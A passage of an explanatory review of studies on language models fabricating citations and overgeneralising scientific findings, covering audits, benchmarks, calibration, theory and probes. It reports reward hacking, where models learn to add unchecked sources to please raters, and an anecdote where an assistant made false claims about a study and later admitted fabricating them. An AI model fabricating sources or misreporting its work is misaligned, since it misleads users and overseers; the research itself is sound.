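Newer models weren't always better in this audit. GPT-5-mini fabricated less than the older GPT-4o-mini under both thresholds, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated more than Haiku 3.5 under both (22.8% versus 19.2% under the looser threshold).

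Every model fabricated more when Naser asked for "recent and influential" references than for "seminal and foundational" ones. The rates were 74.1% for recent references and 55.0% for seminal ones. Both are above the audit's overall rate, so they must come from only part of the data, and the gap between them is more informative than the rates themselves. Naser suggests that older, famous papers appear many times in the training text, while recent ones may appear rarely or not at all.

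The differences between subjects fit that explanation. Under the stricter threshold, the rate was 26.6% in artificial intelligence, where much of the literature is free online, and 50.1% in structural engineering, where most journals require a subscription. Naser also cites a test by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

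Naser also gave the models the same topics without asking for references, and none of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that prompts induce fabrication and that it isn't intrinsic to the models. The first claim is reasonable, but the second goes too far, because a model that isn't asked for a citation has little reason to invent one. The program that searched these responses also used stricter criteria for what counted as a citation.

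Citations were more likely to be real when a model repeated them. Naser ran each prompt three times, and 88.9% of the citations that a model gave at least twice matched a real work, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. Agreement between models was an even better sign, since 95.6% of the titles that three or more models produced were real, compared with 16.5% of those that only one produced. These checks probably work because a model can invent many different titles, so an invented one is less likely to recur than a real one it remembers. But they favour famous papers, so a researcher who relied on them would discard many real but obscure references.

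Language models still make errors when prompts ask for fewer citations. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references. With unconstrained prompts, unsupported claims in the text were the more common problem. The sample is small, but the pattern matters when comparing fabrication rates. A prompt that produces fewer false references may produce more claims without any reference, which would look like an improvement if only false references were counted.

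### When the model can see or search for sources

Models rarely invent references when the prompt contains a list of papers to choose from. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), researchers showed models a set of papers and let them cite about ten. In the first round, at most 1.2% of any model's citations matched nothing on the list. The figure was 0.36% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the worst headline rate in Naser's audit. The tasks are different, but the large gap between Haiku's two rates suggests access to sources can matter more than the choice of model.

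If the models in Queen and Zou's rerun had search, it could therefore explain some of the low rates. But search isn't essential, since the best models in the Thai test by Akarajaradwong and colleagues did almost as well from memory, though statute sections are easier to guess than paper titles.

Search is less effective at getting the details right. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search switched on, for references to 931 real papers in BibTeX, a format that many scientists use to store bibliographic details. Each prompt gave the paper's title and authors, with longer author lists shortened to the first author and "et al." Because the prompts named real papers, the study tested whether the references were accurate, not whether models invent papers.

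The models got 83.6% of the individual fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were completely correct. The researchers scored about eight fields per entry. If errors were independent, the share of fully correct entries would be about

$$0.836^{8.2} \approx 23\%$$

The actual share was more than twice that, so the errors were concentrated in fewer entries. Some of these entries had the wrong author, title and venue, which Rao and Callison-Burch describe as the substitution of a whole entry. Others had a formatting or numerical mistake in a single field.

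Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as evidence that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. That may be true, but one of their checks suggests another cause. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 59.7% on artificial intelligence papers from 2025 to 34.6% on those from 2026. The model should not have remembered either group, since its developer gives its knowledge cutoff as October 2024. The researchers attribute the drop to search engines, which had not yet indexed many of the newest papers.

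They then gave the models the stored bibliographic record for each paper and had them revise their first answers. The share of completely correct entries rose to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of the revisions introduced a new error.

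## Experiments on scientific explanations and summaries

In November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta released Galactica, a language model for science. A researcher could ask it for an equation, a literature review or an encyclopedia-style article, and it would generate the text without searching for anything. The paper *Galactica* (Taylor et al., 2022) describes a curated training set of papers, reference works and scientific databases, whereas most models of the time learned from web text that nobody had selected for quality.

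Galactica did better than other models on several tests. It scored 68.2% on a test of its knowledge of equations, compared with 49.0% for GPT-3, and 20.4% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 8.8% for a Google model more than four times its size. It set a record of 52.9% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, according to the Galactica abstract that *LitLLMs, LLMs for Literature Review* (2024) reproduces. But it still got almost a third of the equations and nearly half of the medical questions wrong.

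Meta put a public demonstration of the model online and withdrew it within days, after users had posted examples of its output. The text was fluent but full of false statements and invented papers, and it included an encyclopedia-style article on the history of bears in space. Training on good sources had taught the model the style of scientific writing but had not made its statements reliable.

Unlike Galactica's users, people can now give a model the paper they want explained or let it search for sources. Both options make invented references much rarer, but an explanation can still be wrong even when every source is real.

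### What counts as an overgeneralisation

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), accepted by the journal *Royal Society Open Science*, is the largest study of summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee, a philosopher and a physician, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The models summarized 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full articles on clinical studies.

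The researchers looked for conclusions that were broader in the summary than in the original. A study's findings are about particular people at a particular time, so careful authors write that a treatment "reduced" symptoms in the patients they studied. An overgeneralisation restates such a finding as a general truth. The researchers counted three forms: dropping the quantity or group, which leaves a generic statement such as "parental warmth is protective"; changing the past tense to the present; and turning a finding into a recommendation.

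The table shows four of their examples.

| In the original | In the model's summary | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers | It "is associated" with fewer of them | The patients studied became patients in general |
| The results support using the Mediterranean diet for heart patients | The diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach | A finding became a recommendation |
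| At two weekly doses, dulaglutide beat a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | It is "an effective and safe treatment option" for them | The doses, the period and the comparison disappeared |
| Each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes | Each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk" | An association became a cause |

The last example is the most serious, although Peters and Chin-Yee list it as a change of tense. Women with healthier habits may differ from other women in ways that also affect their risk, so an association doesn't show that changing a habit would lower that risk.

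### One false word

Another of their examples shows how small the error can be. Some patients may lose a leg because its blood flow is so poor and surgeons can't reopen or bypass the blocked arteries. A newer procedure sends blood into the foot through a vein instead. The abstract of one study concludes that this procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients without conventional options.

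According to the summary from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, the study concluded that the procedure "is a safe and effective treatment option" for these patients. The word "effective" is false. The abstract uses "successful" to mean that surgeons could complete the procedure, but a procedure is effective only if patients do better than they would have done without it. The same sentence of the summary also includes a claim of "significant benefits in amputation-free survival and limb salvage".

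DeepSeek's sentence begins "The study concluded that" and calls the procedure effective, but effectiveness is not part of the study's conclusion. The procedure may well be effective, and results elsewhere in the study may suggest that it is. A reader who looked up the study would find that it exists and covers the right procedure and patients. To catch the error, they would have to compare DeepSeek's sentence with the conclusion almost word by word.

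### How often it happened

Peters and Chin-Yee classed a text as broad if it contained at least one conclusion of the three kinds. Scientists also write such conclusions, so the baseline is the share of original texts that were broad, which was 20% for the 100 medical abstracts. The table shows how often summaries of those abstracts were broad, first with a plain request for a summary and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

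| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

They describe Llama 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely to be broad than the abstracts, which can't be true of the shares, because 39 times 20% is far more than 100%. The figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the share of broad texts divided by the share of the rest. For the plain request, the raw figures give

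$$\frac{0.89/0.11}{0.20/0.80} \approx 32$$

and the statistical model, which adjusts for the prompt and other conditions, gives 39. The share itself rose about four and a half times.

To compare the models with people, the researchers took human summaries of the 100 full articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new studies for other doctors. These summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones, but the difference in frequency would be smaller. If 20% of the human summaries had been broad, for example, about 55% of the models' summaries would have been.

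That comparison included only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. It left out the Claude models, whose summaries of abstracts were not significantly broader than the originals, although Claude 3.7 came close to significance (p = 0.064). The human writers were unusually careful. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that university press offices have more reason to exaggerate, so models might compare better with them.

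A more basic problem is that the measure depends heavily on tense. Generic statements are in the present tense by definition, and recommendations usually are too. In the detailed results for the four older models, the number of summaries that became broad equals the number that moved from past to present tense, for every model and prompt. A change from "was associated" to "is associated" therefore counts as much as the word "effective" in the DeepSeek summary, though many readers would barely notice it. Tense wasn't the only change, since GPT-4 Turbo also turned a quantified finding into a generic one in 51 of 200 summaries. The percentages show how often models departed from the original wording, but only some of those departures would mislead anyone. The researchers didn't judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims.

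### Asking for accuracy

Across all the models, telling them not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The share of broad conclusions rose by 41 percentage points for DeepSeek and by four for Llama, but fell for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking the models to work step by step made no significant difference overall.

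Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction could work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. They haven't tested this, and they warn against treating models like people. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is, did help. At zero, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7, a common setting. However, most people who use a chatbot through its website can't change the temperature.

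They also propose that developers add a hidden instruction telling models to report results in the past tense. That would improve scores on their measure, but it wouldn't fix the worst errors. DeepSeek would then have written that the procedure "was" effective, which the study still didn't conclude.

The newest models in the experiment were those available in March 2025. ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised much more than the older models from the same companies, but ChatGPT-4.5 overgeneralised less than GPT-4 Turbo. Because there was no steady trend, the percentages are a poor guide to how the models of late 2026 would do.

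### Checking cited claims against their sources

A person with a scientific question often has no paper for the model to summarise, so the model has to supply both the explanation and the sources. *HalluHard* (2026) tests this with 950 opening questions on legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming. Another program asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Except on the programming questions, the model must cite a source for each factual statement.

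The researchers took 100 opening questions from each of the three subjects that require citations. They drew up to five claims at random from every answer, or at most 1,500 claims per subject for each model. Taking the same number from long and short answers keeps a model from improving its score just by writing less.

A separate AI system then checked each claim. It searched the web for the cited source, opened the full text where it could, including PDFs, and searched again if it needed more evidence. A claim failed if the reference was false or the source did not support what the model had written. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that failed, except for programming, where it is the share of answers with an invented installation step, software package or function.

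| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2, reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

"Reasoning" means the model generates intermediate steps before answering. Opus with search had the lowest average of all configurations, and the smallest model, GPT-5-nano, had the highest at 85.1%.

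The average combines shares of claims with shares of whole programming answers, and the rates behind it differ greatly between subjects. Search cut Opus's rate by about two thirds on research questions but by only about a quarter on legal cases. GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases was slightly higher with search, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

These rates are not comparable with the 17% to 33% that Magesh and colleagues measured for legal research tools, because those are percentages of whole answers, not of single claims.

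### Real sources that don't support the claim

For research questions, the researchers report separately how often the reference failed and how often the source failed to support the content. The two overlap, since an invented paper can't support anything. If a claim counts as hallucinated when it fails either test, subtracting the reference failures from the total leaves the claims with a real source that doesn't support them. For GPT-5.2 with search, that is

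$$52.6\% - 6.4\% = 46.2\%$$

The last column of the table comes from the same subtraction.

| Model, research questions | All failures | False reference | Real source, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning, with search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% |

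With search, false references fell by more than three quarters for both models. The share of claims citing a real source that did not support them halved for Opus and hardly changed for GPT-5.2. Checking only whether GPT-5.2's sources existed would have missed most of its remaining errors.

The researchers suggest that the two kinds of failure differ because a paper's title appears in many places online, such as reference lists and catalogues, while the details of its method and results may appear only in the paper. A model can therefore get the title right from memory or a quick search but have no reliable source for the details.

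Part of the high rate comes from the tools. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, although the checking system could. A model that had seen only an abstract might misreport a result from the body of the paper. The same model might do much better in a product that can read PDFs.

The gap between the two models is also harder to interpret because they cited different kinds of sources. Claude cited encyclopedias and similar pages much more often, and GPT more often cited research papers. Encyclopedia pages are easy to open and plainly written, which probably makes claims easier to support. A scientist might still prefer the research papers, even if that meant checking more of them.

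A failed claim can still be true, since a model can attach the wrong paper to a correct statement. Opus's rate of 85.6% on medical guidelines without search is the share of statements that readers could not have confirmed from the sources given, not the share that were false. The rates also depend on the accuracy of an automatic checker. The questions were meant to be hard, so ordinary medical questions might produce fewer failures.

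### Longer conversations and obscure facts

In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. A model receives the whole conversation each time it answers, including its own earlier mistakes, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared in later ones. In programming the rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions narrowed the task from building something to fixing one function.

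More reasoning did not consistently lower a model's error rate. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 28.8% with a little, then rose to 33.5% at the medium setting and fell to 25.7% at the highest. Opus stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. More reasoning also led to longer answers with more sources. GPT-5.2 cited 647 different references without reasoning and 920 at the highest setting, so a lower error rate per claim doesn't guarantee that an answer contains fewer errors.

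A smaller experiment in *HalluHard* used 350 short questions to compare models' answers about invented subjects with their answers about obscure real ones. The invented subjects included artworks and research papers, while the real ones included works by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models often declined to answer questions about the invented works but tended to give wrong answers about the obscure ones. Testing a model only on fictional papers could therefore make it look safer than it is for a researcher in a small field.

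All of these models date from 2025. The newest had lower rates than their predecessors (GPT-5.2 averaged 58.8% without reasoning or search, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5), and current models may have improved further.

### Wrong answers with high confidence

If models gave low confidence to their wrong answers, readers would know which ones to check. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six leading models from the summer of 2026 to state their confidence from 0 to 100. His 41 questions are about finance and insurance, not science, but they require the same kind of work in finding facts in several documents and combining them correctly. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with a folder that also contained irrelevant ones.

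The models answered between 83% and 89% of questions correctly when given the relevant documents, and between 68% and 81% when given the full folder. With the full folder, they stated a confidence of 80 or more for 72% of their wrong answers, and below 50 for only 9%.

Sánchez himself shows that the 72% figure is unreliable. The program that graded the answers rejected some correct ones because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" where the answer key had "$8.4 million". After a provisional regrading, the share of wrong answers with high confidence fell to about 50%. The test also required an answer and gave no credit for declining, so it couldn't measure how often a model would otherwise have declined to answer.

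Some models' confidence ratings were more informative than others'. With only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol rated its confidence at 90 or higher on all 123 answers, but the grader marked 17% of them wrong. Checking only the answers rated below 90 would therefore have caught none of the errors. Claude Fable 5 rated 97 answers at 90 or higher, with an average of 94.5, and got 94.8% of them right. With the full folder, its accuracy on answers rated 90 or higher fell to 88.9%, while its average confidence fell by only one point.

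An answer can also be partly right, which a single confidence score can't express. Sánchez describes a case from his own work on the paper, when he used Fable 5 as an assistant. It produced accurate tables from his results files but made false statements about the study in the same responses. It misdescribed what one of his programs did and wrongly stated that the paper had no test of questions requiring many steps. It also wrote a critique based on an account of the study's design that it hadn't checked.

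The tone was the same throughout, and the correct numbers made the rest look reliable. He noticed that the descriptions contradicted each other, so he went back to the source documents. When he confronted the model, it replied, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." This single incident doesn't show how often such mixtures occur, but it does show why checking an answer's figures is not enough to verify the accompanying explanation.

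## Why models fabricate sources

Pretraining, the stage before post-training, produces a *base model*, which continues text but often ignores instructions. Pretraining can explain why a model invents details it hasn't learned. Post-training ought to correct this, so researchers also have to explain why fabrication persists. One recent experiment suggests that post-training makes it more common.

### Errors from predicting text

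In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that ordinary pretraining leads to false output even if every training document is true. False statements in the training text may also cause errors.

Their proof links writing to an easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the kind of text the model learned from, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every possible text. If there are $|E|$ plausible falsehoods, a statement counts as "judged valid" when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. The theorem is

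$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of the test it gets wrong, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance. For a language model, $\delta$ is the gap between how often it produces statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in real text. Pretraining pushes this gap towards zero.

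Take a person whose birthday never appeared in the training text. With nothing to go on, the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The model therefore rejects them all. It is right about the false dates but wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is one half. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero, and the theorem gives

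$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{364} \approx 99.7\%$$

If the model names a date anyway, it will be wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, lists that belief as a common misconception. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, but it would be terrible at predicting text. The theorem applies to models that imitate their training text well, which finished assistants no longer have to do.

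### Facts that appear only once

The theorem also gives a rough idea of how many errors to expect, using an estimate that Alan Turing devised for another purpose. Suppose that in a large sample of citations from legal briefs, a fifth are to cases that appear only once. Then roughly a fifth of the citations in the next brief will be to cases that the sample doesn't contain.

A calibrated base model imitates this pattern. It produces statements about rarely mentioned people or cases about as often as real text does, but for many of them it has no fact to reproduce. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts with no pattern behind them, the error rate has a floor:

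$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

$N$ is the number of training examples, $s$ is the share of them whose fact appears exactly once, and $|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Ignoring the formula's other terms, a base model gets at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of them appear exactly once. The other terms lower this minimum, especially for small collections. With perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is 7.7% for a million examples and 18.9% for a billion.

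In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) controlled how often each fact appeared in the training data to test whether models generate more falsehoods when more facts appear only once. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. Small neural language models fine-tuned on invented biographies showed the same pattern.

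The researchers then deliberately made the models less calibrated. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40% in one small model, which is consistent with the theory. In two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8% to 10%. The experiments therefore support the theory, but whether repetition reduces hallucination depends on the model. Kalai and Vempala, who helped develop the theory, also reviewed the paper for the journal.

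The earliest version of the theory, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, is weak in how it defines a fact. *Innovation* (2026) notes that this version has no notion of truth apart from the training documents, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia is a hallucination. On that definition, an invented paper would become a fact if enough real papers cited it. The 2025 version avoids this problem by assuming a division into valid statements and errors.

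A bigger difficulty is that references don't obviously fit the theory, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) admit in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later, peer-reviewed version of their work. Papers appear on home pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so few should be mentioned only once. Yet models have often invented references. The group suggests that the model itself may be at fault, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That explanation is plausible but much less specific than the floor.

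### Rarely cited papers and cases

Direct tests of memory support part of that suggestion. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all without search, the title and year of a real paper and asked who wrote it. The 9,108 papers covered eight sciences and ranged from uncited work to papers with thousands of citations.

The error rate for each answer was the share of names that were wrong or missing:

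$$\frac{H+U}{M+H+U}$$

$M$ is the number of correct names, $H$ is the number of invented names, and $U$ is the number of real authors the model left out. If a paper has three authors and the model lists one of them and one invented name, the error rate is 3/4.

For papers with at most two citations, the average error rate was above 98% for every model. For the most cited papers, it fell to 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude. Each doubling of a paper's citations lowered the odds of an error by about a third, after allowing for the field, year, title length and number of authors. The models also listed too many authors for papers that had few. For single-author papers, they gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were invented.

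Citation counts stand in for how often a paper appears in the training text, which the companies don't publish. A search of two large open collections of training text rarely found papers with four or fewer citations, though it missed titles with different capitalization or punctuation. Over a third of the 1.9 million papers the group sampled from have at most two citations. The assumption that most papers are mentioned repeatedly may therefore be wrong for much of the literature, and Kalai and colleagues may have set aside their lower bound too readily.

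In a second test, GPT-4o chose between a paper's real author list and three lists from other papers in the same field. Even for papers with at most two citations, it scored 79% after a correction for lucky guesses. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model has often learned the information but can't retrieve it unprompted. GPT-4o may have answered some questions by matching the title to researchers who work on that subject, without having stored the paper. Its score dropped when the false lists included a real collaborator of the first author, but it stayed well above chance.

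The models couldn't decline to answer in the test, so its error rates are higher than a user would see. The test also didn't include court cases, where the evidence on obscurity is mixed. Dahl and colleagues found fewer errors on prominent Supreme Court decisions, but in Liu and colleagues' drafting experiment the model that cited the least famous cases fabricated the least. Obscurity predicts errors well when someone asks about a particular source, but less well when the model can choose what to cite.

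### Tests that reward guessing

Weak memory explains why a model lacks the right answer, but the model could still admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess instead because developers compare them using tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing scores better on average, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave some, but possibly less than for an answer with factual errors.

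Their remedy is to deduct points for errors and to state the deduction in the question. If a test should encourage answers only above a confidence of $t$, the penalty is $t/(1-t)$. A model with a probability $c$ of being right can then expect a score of

$$c - (1-c)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $c$ is greater than $t$. For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 version gives 2, which is a misprint.) A model that is 50% sure can expect $0.5 - 0.5 \times 3 = -1$ point if it answers and 0 if it declines, so it should decline. Under ordinary scoring, the same guess is worth half a point. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.2 points under the penalty and should answer.

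The choice of scoring can change which of two OpenAI models ranks higher. On a set of short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini, which declined most questions, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, but if each wrong answer lost a point, it would score −56.2 per hundred questions, against −4.8 for GPT-5-mini. When both models were told to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's.

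Models can misjudge their chances of being right even when they are told the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues gave the same questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and told them the scoring rule. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

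The group showed which behaviour the tests reward, but did not train one model under each scoring rule and compare them. Test scores influence which models and methods a company keeps, so the tests probably affect training, but the size of the effect is unknown. Companies can also value reliability for other reasons. The group reports that several post-training methods have reduced hallucination, even though the tests have hardly changed.

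The idea that models guess because grading rewards it explains invented birthdays better than invented citations. A guessed birthday has one chance in 365 of being right, but a guessed case citation will almost never earn the point. If the grader checks, inventing a case scores the same as declining to answer. Inventing one scores higher only if the grader doesn't check and prefers answers that look well sourced.

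### Rewards for looking well sourced

*Reward hacking* occurs when a model scores well on a measure of success while doing worse at what the measure is meant to track. In post-training, people or other models often rate a model's answers. If those raters favor answers with sources but seldom look the sources up, training could teach the model to supply sources whether or not they exist.

Zain Naboulsi of the company Sparq tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, publishing his predictions before he queried any model. He wrote 900 questions, split equally among US federal case law, general science and medicine. A third ask about well-known sources that a competent model should remember. Another third ask about real sources with few citations, mostly between 2 and 49, which a model probably can't recall. The rest ask for sources that don't exist, so any citation a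 model gives is either fabricated or irrelevant.

He put the questions to open models at four stages of training: the base model, a version trained to imitate example answers, a version trained further on pairs of better and worse answers, and the finished release. He tested three such series, with 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which gave twelve models and 43,200 responses. He counted a response as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation, and as honest if it contained no citations.

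On the questions about obscure sources, the estimated share of fabricated responses rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the finished ones. Much of this rise occurs because base models seldom cite anything. Only 5% of responses from the 13-billion-parameter base model contained a citation, compared with 76% from its finished version. A response without a citation can't contain a fabricated one, so the low rate for base models doesn't show that the citations they do give are reliable.

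Changing the prompt gives a cleaner comparison because the model stays the same. The table shows the estimated share of fabricated responses across all three question types.

| Models | Question alone | Asked for at least two citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 percentage points. Longer answers don't explain the effect, since asking for a long answer without mentioning sources raised the post-trained figure only to about 45%. When Naboulsi added three more models, the difference was still 41.5 points, and base models as a group hardly changed when he asked for citations. He doesn't know why one base model, Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like a post-trained model, with a raw fabrication rate that rose from 48% to 72% when he asked for them.

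Post-training raised fabrication about as steeply for well-known sources as for obscure ones, and slightly more steeply for well-known sources in the fifteen-model experiment. Naboulsi had predicted that reward hacking would make the rise steepest for obscure sources, because he thought the incentive to fabricate was strongest when a real source exists but the model can't produce it. The twelve-model experiment had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he expected, but the fifteen-model experiment had an 83% chance and didn't detect one either.

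This counts against his version of the theory but doesn't rule out reward hacking in general. A model that had learned that raters like citations might add them to every answer. The timing of the rise is harder to reconcile with the theory. Most of it had happened by the end of the step in which the models learned to imitate example answers, and no rater scores their output in that step. Rewards could still have contributed indirectly if the example answers came from models trained on raters' scores.

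Instruction-following explains the results at least as well as reward hacking does. Post-training teaches a model to do what the user asks, and a model that follows a request for two sources without having them will invent them. Some of the court cases fit this explanation. Schwartz asked for more cases and got them, and GPT-4o treated Hancock's "[cite]" as a request. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to train otherwise identical models with different rewards, for example by having raters check the sources for only one of them.

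The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model with web search made most of the difficult decisions about which citations were real. Naboulsi, the only person to check the labels, reviewed 150 by hand. He found that 78% of the citations labelled as fabricated were fabricated, and that the labels had caught 78% of the fabrications. Partway through the work, the judging model also became more likely to label citations as fabricated, though he found no sign that this affected the comparison between training stages. The largest model he tested had 72 billion parameters, and he tested none of the leading commercial systems, which fabricate far less in other experiments.

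### Why a confident tone reveals little

The theory of pretraining errors also explains why invented citations look real. Models learn grammar, spelling and tone well because these follow patterns that recur throughout the training text. The format of a legal citation and the measured voice of a judgment or journal article are patterns of this kind. But the page on which a particular case begins is an arbitrary fact that cannot be inferred from such patterns, so a model can write a correctly formatted citation to a case that does not exist.

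A reader can learn something from a confident tone only if the model uses it less often when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and sounds confident in 99% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. The odds that a confident answer is right are

$$\frac{0.80}{0.20} \times \frac{0.99}{0.95} \approx 4.17$$

or about 80.7%. The tone has told the reader almost nothing. These figures are invented, but Sánchez also found high stated confidence on many wrong answers.

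Post-training may make fabrication worse. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right. The match was poorer afterwards, according to OpenAI's data, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce. Ordinary scoring also favours precise answers. When a model lacks the information to give an exact date, guessing "September 30" can earn a point but "sometime in autumn" probably won't, even though the vaguer answer is more honest.

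### Signals of fabrication inside a model

A model's internal calculations contain more information about its reliability than its prose does. As a model processes text, it turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can train a simple program, called a *probe*, to look for patterns in those lists.

Zhong and colleagues used a probe to read the hidden states of two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, just before they began to answer. From the hidden state, the probe could estimate how widely cited the paper in the question was. Its estimates accounted for about 60% of the variation in citations (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 13% for a program that saw only the title. The less prominent the paper appeared in the hidden state, the more names the model got wrong. The group estimates that this signal accounts for 67%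 of the link between citations and errors in Qwen and 52% in Mistral.

That is only a correlation, so the researchers also suppressed the signal. The models then made more mistakes on papers they had previously got right, and suppressing random patterns of the same strength did less harm. This suggests that the models use the signal, or something closely tied to it, when they recall authors. Because the prompt demanded an answer, the experiment doesn't explain why the models name authors for papers that register as obscure.

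Naboulsi looked for a signal of fabrication itself in an 8-billion-parameter model. He scored each probe by how often it ranked a random fabricated citation as more suspect than a random real one, so 50% is chance. A probe trained to tell true general statements from false ones scored 95% on such statements but 43% on citations, no better than chance. A probe trained on citations scored 89% on citations from questions it had not seen. Question difficulty didn't explain this result, because a probe for difficulty scored only 52%.

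The hidden states of fabricated and real citations differ, but not in the way that those of false and true statements do. The probe showed that a program can learn this difference from labelled examples. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses the difference when it writes, so it doesn't establish that the model knows it is lying. The result also comes from a compressed copy of one small model, because Naboulsi couldn't afford to run the larger one he had planned to use.

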